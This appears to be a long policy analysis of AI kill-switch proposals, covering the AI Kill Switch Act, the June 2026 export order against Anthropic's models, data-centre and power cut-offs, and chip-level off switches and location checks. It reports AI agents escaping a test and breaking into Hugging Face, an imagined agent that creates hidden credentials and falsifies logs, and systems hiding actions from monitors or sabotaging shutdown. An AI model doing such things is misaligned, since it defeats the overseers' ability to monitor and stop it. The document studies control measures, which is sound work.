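Officials can learn from an incident report that something has gone wrong with an AI model, but they may have no power to stop the model. Several proposals would therefore require a kill switch, a way to stop or slow a model or the hardware it runs on. The proposals differ on who would control the switch. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the main American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. His co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act a month earlier.

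Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* that the model was looking for the answer key to its cyber security test and took tens of thousands of actions after leaving the test environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the attacking agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released.

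### What the bill would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets two thresholds. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an online service and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The act exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

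Read literally, the revenue test would leave out a lab's newest model, which has no earnings from the previous year. CISA, which would run the scheme for the Department of Homeland Security, could close this gap when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and every year after that. The bill doesn't clearly cover a developer that only publishes its model weights for others to download, and nobody could recall all of those copies.

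The government could act after any of four kinds of incident:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
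- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm. The fourth is very broad and might cover an agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task faster. The main limit is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Officials must also determine that an incident has occurred, so they could not use the emergency power because they suspected one was coming.

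None of this applies to incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that helped prompt it. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test no longer qualified once the models reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applied.

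A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement also mentions slowing a model, but the bill leaves that as a possible part of a graduated set of measures for CISA to consider. These could also include disabling one of the model's abilities or moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

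The secretary of homeland security would give the order, acting through CISA's director. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need approval from them or a judge. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would check compliance through audits, inspections or telemetry (data a system automatically sends about its own operation).

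A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

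In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus. If it fails, he can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers. However, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) notes that the president promised before the election to be "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Republicans have proposed shutdown requirements too, but the Senate blocked one of them, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, in September.

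### Who would hold the switch

Under Lieu's bill, the government would order a developer to use its own shutdown switch. The bill gives officials no password, key or connection to the lab's controls, so the order would have no effect until the lab's employees acted on it. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the proposal a backdoor, but a backdoor lets someone in without the owner's help.

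If CISA held shutdown switches for every lab, an intruder in CISA's network could turn off all the covered models without deceiving anyone at the labs. Under the bill as written, the same intruder could send a convincing order, but the models would shut down only if the labs obeyed it. Relying on the labs to carry out the order offers no protection if the intruder controls a lab's own software. CALEA's rule that a carrier's employee must activate each wiretap has the same weakness.

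*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should have their own kill switches, because a regulator with evidence of an emergency might need to stop several companies at once and has no infrastructure for doing so. It also suggests an international switch. Speed is a serious argument for these switches, as finding the right people at a company and persuading them could take hours or days. But an attacker would value that speed just as much. Some proposals, including one from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would make AI chips run only with a valid licence, which could also give whoever issues the licences a kill switch.

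CISA's rules could blur the distinction. Telemetry might become a permanent link between the labs and the government, although a link that only carries data out would not let anyone stop a model. The power to suspend accounts also needs care, because the secretary could identify accounts that pose a risk of an incident or a violation of the law. CISA and the labs would therefore probably keep lists of users the government suspects, which would be worth stealing for the same reason as a wiretap target list.

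### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government had already shut down two models without a kill switch law. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company says the letter required it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

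The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the effect a global kill switch in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He wrote that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it was an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations. Such a letter lets Commerce immediately require a company to get a licence for particular exports, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

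It is unclear whether the regulations reach this far. They cover technology as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A model's weights fit this description fairly well, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Commerce could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend it to remote access.

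Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Commerce lifted the controls later in June, according to Roll Call, and Anthropic restored both models.

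Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the administration's real goal was "to block use by everyone, Americans included". Sacks's account partly supports this, since the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it altogether. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the order came ten days after President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. Companies could reasonably conclude that the government would not tell them in advance what would get a model shut down.

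Lieu's bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because its four kinds of incident do not include a tester getting round a safeguard. But it would not repeal the export rules, so Commerce could use them again. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. He wanted these decisions to rely on third-party assessments and to have protections against political favouritism. Lieu's bill provides for court review but requires no outside assessment before an order.

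### What labs can already do

The June shutdown shows that a lab can quickly stop serving a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic did so within hours and without a statutory kill switch, but it had no way to cut off some customers and leave the rest connected. The bill would require labs to be able to suspend particular accounts, users and patterns of use, but that would not be enough to sort customers by nationality. For that, a lab would probably have to collect passports or similar documents, which would also be a target for hackers.

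Companies also sell more precise controls for agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the halt order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". This is the vendor's own claim, and it could hardly apply to credentials the vendor does not know about.

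A lab's shutdown switch also doesn't stop copies of the model running elsewhere. A customer may have licensed the weights and installed them on its own machines, or a thief may have stolen them. An agent can also start programs on other companies' computers, and those programs may keep running after the model behind the agent has stopped.

Labs can already meet much of what the bill demands. The bill would mainly make that ability compulsory, encourage finer controls, and let the government decide when a lab must use them. A shutdown order is a weaker example of a mandated access point than a wiretap system, because a lab needs to be able to turn off its own product anyway, while a phone company has little use for intercept equipment except to serve the government.

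### How someone could misuse a shutdown

An attacker could forge an order. The bill does not specify how a lab should check that an order is genuine, and the possible penalty of $20 million a day gives the lab a reason to obey before checking. The June letter arrived late on a Friday afternoon, a time a forger might also choose. A lab could protect itself by calling CISA on a number it already had. A simple forgery would then fail, or at worst cause an outage of a few hours. A forged order would be harder to detect if the attacker was inside CISA's systems and could send it from a real official's account.

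A genuine order may be just as harmful if somebody has deceived or coerced the official who gives it. An attacker with access to a lab's logs could plant evidence that a model was hiding its actions from a monitor, which is enough to trigger the bill's emergency power. An official might also act under political pressure. After the June order, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the Pentagon's earlier decision to exclude Anthropic, and some people saw the order as part of a campaign against the company. No public evidence proves that motive. But checking an order's signature would not reveal such a motive, and the company's first appeal would go to the secretary who had issued the order.

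An intruder who stole an administrator's account at the lab could stop the model directly, without going through the government. This danger already exists, but it would grow if labs responded to the law by building a single control that stops a model everywhere at once. Today an administrator might have to take several separate steps. Salt Typhoon reportedly took over an account at an American carrier that gave access to more than 100,000 routers, which shows the risk of putting so much control in one account. An intruder who wanted a dangerous model to keep running could instead disable the control or send CISA a false confirmation that the model had stopped.

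An employee who is allowed to shut down a model could do so without breaking in, whether out of anger, for money or under a threat from a foreign intelligence service. Labs can require a second person to approve the shutdown, though this slows it down.

The timing could matter more than the method. An attacker who planned to break into banks or hospitals could first turn off the model their security teams rely on. Officials meant the June order to keep the models away from attackers, but it also hurt cyber defenders, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. For a longer campaign, an attacker might prefer to slow the model slightly, since customers would probably blame heavy demand.

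A lab can reverse a false shutdown by restarting the model, since it still has the weights, but a phone company cannot undo the theft of a target list by a foreign intelligence service. The outage may still do permanent damage if the model was helping to run a hospital or a power grid.

### Switches at data centres

Officials may need another way to stop a model if its developer can't or won't. In Britain, the government rejected an amendment proposed in 2026 that would have required data centres to have shutdown equipment and hold drills in using it.

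The drills were probably the most useful part. Lieu's bill would require a lab to maintain the ability to stop a model, but it doesn't expressly require the lab to practise, and CISA's mandatory check comes only after an emergency order. A drill might reveal that the person with the right password is unavailable, or that a customer's system fails when the model is shut down.

A requirement to install shutdown equipment in data centres is harder to justify. A data centre often serves many customers, so shutting it down to stop one model could also take unrelated services offline. The equipment would exist only because the government required it, and an attacker who could operate it could shut down everything in the building. The risk would depend largely on the design. A remote hacker could not pull a lever in a guarded room, but might be able to use a switch that officials can operate remotely.

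### Cutting the electricity

People often suggest pulling the plug as a last resort. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper published in October, examined whether American authorities could do it. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. They place a power cut at the end of a series of responses, each of which can fail:

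| Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
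| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has been compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

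Lieu's bill deals mainly with the second and third of these responses, and the British amendment with the fourth.

Colgan and colleagues base their case on an attack that falls short of threatening civilisation, because officials might disregard the law if the threat were that severe. They imagine a medium-sized firm that licenses a model's weights, adapts the model for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates extra credentials for itself and gives the firm falsified logs. An order to the original developer would achieve nothing, because the developer doesn't control the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

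Even if the hardware is in a known building, cutting the power might not work, because data centres have backup supplies. These kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. The right building may also be hard to find. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites.

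The paper diagnoses a problem and does not propose a new power. It covers only American law and only cases where the agent cannot quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer to almost any device, and cutting off the electricity would be unlikely to stop those agents.

Congress could let officials disconnect data centres from the grid more quickly, but utilities might then build remote controls to carry out such orders, and hostile states would try to break into them. Backup power would reduce the effect of both a lawful order and an attack through those controls. A rule that let officials disable the backup power too would make their orders more effective, but it would also make an attack more dangerous.

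### Could the switch itself cause a disaster?

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to the bill. It opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the humans trying to stop it. The article dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that makes for bad policy. Still, the scenario shows a limit of the bill, because a switch that depends on the same servers and passwords would fail when the lab most needed it.

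According to CyberScoop's article, a mandatory shutdown mechanism becomes a point of failure in banking, power grids and water systems as AI agents become part of them. If a single model ran many of these services, turning it off at the wrong moment could indeed be disastrous.

But the bill would create only part of that risk. Customers choose to depend on a model that its developer can already turn off, as Anthropic's customers found in June. The bill would add occasions for a shutdown and perhaps a faster way to carry one out. This supports the claim that a badly designed switch could cause a disaster, which is a weaker claim than the Examiner's headline.

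CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The comparison is loose because, as the article concedes, the chip threatened the confidentiality of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. The flaw that Matt Blaze found in the chip in 1994 also differs from the danger the article describes, because it let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, and did not let outsiders read their messages. The closest equivalent would be a model, or the person running it, disabling a kill switch that still appeared to work.

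The article's other objections are stronger. Revenue and computing cost are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is, and CISA would have wide discretion. Foreign governments may also hesitate to rely on American models that the US government can order offline. The June order had already given them reason to worry, but a statute with penalties would make the power more visible. The article instead recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These measures would not stop a model already causing harm, but they could make such an emergency less likely.

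Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, also prefers compulsory monitoring, according to Giella. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves and then resist being turned off. The Hugging Face incident supports only part of this claim. OpenAI's models did get into another company's computers without permission, but no published account suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop them. Monitoring and shutdown work better together, since a lab has to notice a problem before it can shut a model down.

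The best argument for the bill is that a lab may be unprepared or reluctant to shut down a model, even one that does not resist. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. A lab may assume that it can stop a model, then discover during an emergency that it has forgotten a service or a customer's copy. It may also hesitate because it loses money and customers every hour the model is offline. A law can make the lab prepare and let someone without that financial interest make the decision.

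A law could also replace improvisation with a known procedure, but only if it is clear enough. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it is still dangerously unclear who should be able to trigger the proposed switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill gives the secretary of homeland security the power to trigger them, but it leaves much of the other two questions to CISA's rules and the secretary's judgement of what is proportionate.

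Those rules could also reduce the harm from a mistaken or malicious shutdown. If a hospital's software can switch to an earlier model within seconds, its patients are much safer when the current one becomes unavailable, whether because of CISA, a hacker or an ordinary fault. The bill obliges CISA to consider requiring such a fallback, but doesn't oblige it to impose the requirement.

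## Off switches and location checks in AI chips

A shutdown order to a developer has no effect on a stolen copy of its model running on somebody else's computers. But any copy of a frontier model needs specialised chips, and several research groups have proposed building controls into these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why chips are attractive for this purpose. Each chip is a physical object in one place, and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced ones, whereas people can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere.

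A chip could report where it is, stop working unless somebody keeps renewing its permission, or report what it has been used for. Researchers have worked out designs for all three, mostly using digital signatures. The signer has a private key, which must stay secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message is genuine. The security risk depends largely on whether the private key is inside the chip or with an authority outside it.

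### A location check

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay between a server's request and the chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Measurements from several servers each give a circle on a map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

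These circles are large because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. A regulator can shrink them by estimating the usual delays on each route, but an owner with an unusually direct private connection could then make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not always which side of a border it is on.

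The chip must receive a challenge and answer promptly, which is difficult in a data centre cut off from the internet for security. The server that sends the challenge doesn't need to be able to change what the chip does. If the servers go offline, regulators can no longer check where the chips are, but the chips keep working.

Someone who extracted a smuggled chip's private key could load it onto a device in a permitted country, which would then respond to location checks in the chip's place. The chip's owner is the most likely person to do this, because they have the hardware. Each chip has its own key, so they would have to repeat the extraction for every chip.

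An intruder in the location verification system could alter a server's clock so that chips seemed to be in the wrong place, though O'Gara and colleagues note that some methods still work when a proportion of servers are compromised. The intruder could also copy the register of locations, which would show a foreign military roughly where a country's AI computing is. Regulators could also make chips lock when they are in forbidden places, but a wrong location measurement might then stop a lawful customer's work.

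### A licence that runs out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Every block controls some simple but essential function, such as routing data, and has an allowance of operations:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The issuer signs the number with its private key. The result is a licence that works only for that request.
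3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the functions they control. Petrie estimates that each block would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip.

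The issuer of these licences disables a chip by refusing the next licence and waiting for the allowance to run out. It cannot send a command to switch the chip off. Petrie considered such a signal unreliable because the chip might be in an unknown place, shielded and offline. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection, since somebody could carry the request and the licence on a storage device.

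A thief who stole the issuer's private key could defeat the control by making unlimited licences, but could not use the key to stop anyone's chips. Destroying every copy of the key would stop them, because no chip could then get another licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups protect against loss but give a thief more places to steal the key from, so requiring several signers is especially important.

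If the issuer goes offline, the chips stop when their allowance runs out. Petrie suggests that licences should last long enough, perhaps days, for somebody to restore contact. But the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre that restarted its chips during an outage at the issuer could not use them until it had new licences, even if the old ones had days left.

Building the public key into the circuits prevents an intruder from replacing it later, as one did in Juniper's software. An intruder could still alter the design before manufacture, so Petrie wants auditors to take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. But nobody can repair a fixed circuit if its cryptography fails. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may affect some widely used elliptic curves, though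 no government has confirmed this. If the chips relied on a broken curve, anyone who knew how to break it could forge licences for as long as the chips were in use.

Petrie anticipated this kind of failure and proposed mixing several types of block, including one that uses no cryptography. Each non-cryptographic block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each monthly licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret. To forge the next licence, the eavesdropper would have to guess about 25 bits, which have some 33 million possible combinations. If the block accepted one attempt a second, trying them all would take about a year. However, the issuer would have to store every chip's secrets, and someone who stole that database could forge licences for these blocks.

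A simpler version would run in firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, and use security features that chips already have. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Under that scheme, customers must buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they own.

### A processor that reports on the chip's work

Cloud providers cannot vouch for what a lab does in its own data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" inside a protective enclosure. It would measure an AI chip's activity, check the measurements against a rule (for example, a limit on the computing used in one training run), and sign a statement of the result, a step called attestation. A government could verify the statement without seeing the lab's code or model weights.

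The private key that signs these statements stays in the device, and the verifier needs only the public key. The device sends the statements out, so reporting alone gives nobody a way to control the chip. If the verifier goes offline, the device could store its statements and send them later. A thief who extracted the key could issue false statements for that device. A lab might also mislead the verifier, even if the device is working properly, by splitting its work between sites or disguising it as something else.

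But the processor is meant to accept new rules, because AI methods and regulations change. An update would take effect only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it, using keys held outside the chip. Someone who stole enough of these keys could change what every processor looked for. If the processor could also halt its chip, which Petrie and Aarne want for promises about future use, the thief could stop the chips too. In that version, the chips might also stop if the people who approve their work could not be reached.

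Petrie and Aarne want the system to be open source so that outsiders can check it for backdoors. They think an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for reporting, but that to enforce a promise about future use, the enclosure should permanently disable the chip before an attacker gets through. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip, and a saboteur with access to the building might trigger one.

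### How ready the designs are, and whom they could resist

The location check is the closest to being ready for use. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank IAPS, found that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap. The other two designs, the licence and the usage report, depend on metering built into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed controls and rated this metering as still requiring research and development. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters were built for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

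Hardware changes would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Firmware would be faster, but an attacker who can physically tamper with a chip may get past its firmware checks.

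The papers classify attackers by their resources and by how much they fear discovery:

- **A company that would not spend much and fears being caught.** A location check or a firmware licence might well be enough, since the company has a business to lose.
- **A well-funded group working in secret.** Petrie designed the security blocks mainly against a clandestine project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. For usage reports, a tamper-evident enclosure should deter such a group if inspectors regularly examine it.
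- **A state that has the chips and doesn't care who knows.** Petrie treats resistance to this attacker as a more ambitious goal. Petrie and Aarne think it requires an enclosure that disables the chip.

These arguments rest on designs, and nobody has yet shown that a finished product can withstand such attackers. Ansari argues that devices should be required to reveal tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, because no device is completely tamper-proof. That standard makes sense for location checks and usage reports. It is less reassuring for an off switch, because a government that discovers the switch has been disabled can no longer use it to stop the chips.

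### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have concentrated on location checks. On 15 May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to stop export-controlled US chips from reaching China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a CSET researcher, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is unknown because the estimate has to allow for undetected smuggling.

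The case for the bill has grown stronger since then. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the export rules has very limited resources, and chips often pass through several firms before they reach a user.

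The bill would not require an off switch. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, timing checks through a trusted server, and other mechanisms that the secretary of commerce may choose. A future secretary might try to use that last, open-ended option for something more intrusive. But the committee's text limits the purpose to detecting diversion, which can be done without the ability to turn a chip off.

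CSET compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and timing checks were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable. It then modelled more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. The bill also describes inspections as "periodic", and Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

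Opponents doubt that the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

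*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes the better objection that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This limits what a location check can achieve, but is no reason to ignore chips that have physically gone to China. Another measure before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with remote use.

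Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 4 December 2026, but was close to doing so. The day before, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. China had already objected in July, when the three measures were first added to the Senate's version of that bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as a new escalation in the rivalry between the two countries.

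### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025, two months after the bill's introduction, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and unnamed American experts who had supposedly called Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely mature. It did not publish evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

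David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, gave a longer answer on 5 August in a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that building such controls into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He rejected the comparison with features that locate or erase a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls.

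Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip. Two federal agencies each kept half of every chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen to encrypted calls. Reber described this as a central weakness that adversaries could exploit, and said knowing about the government's access had undermined users' trust.

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to make this argument. The US government had just agreed to let it resume selling the H20 to China, and Chinese customers were unlikely to want a chip that Washington could track or disable. A tracking rule could also add costs and expose Nvidia to penalties if its customers' chips went missing. These incentives don't make the argument wrong, but they may explain why Nvidia treated very different proposals as the same in its statement.

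### Which designs does Nvidia's argument fit?

The argument fits the licence best, because every chip would depend on an outside issuer whose key would be an obvious target. The comparison with Clipper is still imperfect, since someone with Clipper's stored keys could decrypt private calls, while someone with the issuer's key could only let unauthorised chips run. The greater danger to lawful owners is that an attacker or a hostile official would stop the issuer from renewing licences. A hospital could then lose software that ran on licensed chips, even if nobody had broken into the hospital or the AI lab.

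The argument applies only partly to usage reports. A processor that only signs measurements is not a kill switch, although it could reveal a lab's plans if it reported too much. Reber's warning applies once the processor can halt the chip and outsiders can change its rules, even if the keys are divided among several parties.

In a passive location check, a server sends a request and the chip replies. An intruder who took over the server could misreport locations but could not read a model's weights or stop it from running, so the check is neither a backdoor into the chip's work nor a kill switch. "Spyware" fits better, because a customer might reasonably object to equipment that reports its location to a foreign government. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, claims that timing checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is fair for what a customer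 does with the chip, but the location records would still need protection. The software that replies to the server could also contain flaws, like any networked program.

Nvidia's conduct supports this distinction. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, newer firms that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The aim is to fight "possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool checks whether chips are where they should be by using signal travel times and data the servers send about themselves. It already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin. Reber had defended software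 that customers choose to use, but these customers will have to use Fleet Intelligence to remain in good standing with Nvidia.

Nvidia's argument also leaves out a power that chip makers already have. Many chips run only firmware signed with the manufacturer's private key, which protects customers against malicious updates but also makes many of them depend on that key. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be able to make existing chips require regular authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. A government could therefore try to obtain an off switch by pressuring the manufacturer, and a thief with the signing key might be able to install one.

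## What makes a required access point safer or more dangerous

The danger of an access point depends on who holds it, whether someone can use it remotely, how many organisations a single break-in exposes, whether its use is secret, whether anyone can notice and undo misuse, and what the holder can do with it. For example, a thief with a chip maker's signing key might be able to install an off switch in other people's computers, while a thief with a file of incident reports could only read it.

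| Access point | Who holds it | Usable remotely? | What one break-in exposes | Is its use secret? | Can anyone notice and undo misuse? | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap systems at US carriers | Each carrier or its contractor | Yes | One carrier's targets, or several carriers' at a shared contractor | Yes | Reading leaves little trace; theft is permanent | Read; start or suppress taps |
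| Google's database of orders | Google | Reportedly yes | One company's targets over several years | Yes | Google noticed the attack; theft is permanent | Read |
| FBI network with surveillance returns | FBI | Yes, through a supplier | Possibly targets at many carriers | Yes | The FBI noticed odd logs; theft is permanent | Read |
| Vodafone Greece's switches | Vodafone, without the control software | Probably | One carrier's customers | Yes | A fault revealed the taps after months | Copy calls |
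| Juniper's firewalls | Whoever knew the matching key | Yes, with a recording of the traffic | Every customer with an affected version | Yes | Nobody noticed for over three years; recordings stay readable | Read traffic |
| CISA's chemical-security portal | CISA | Yes | Many chemical plants | Filings are confidential | CISA noticed in three days; theft would be permanent | Read |
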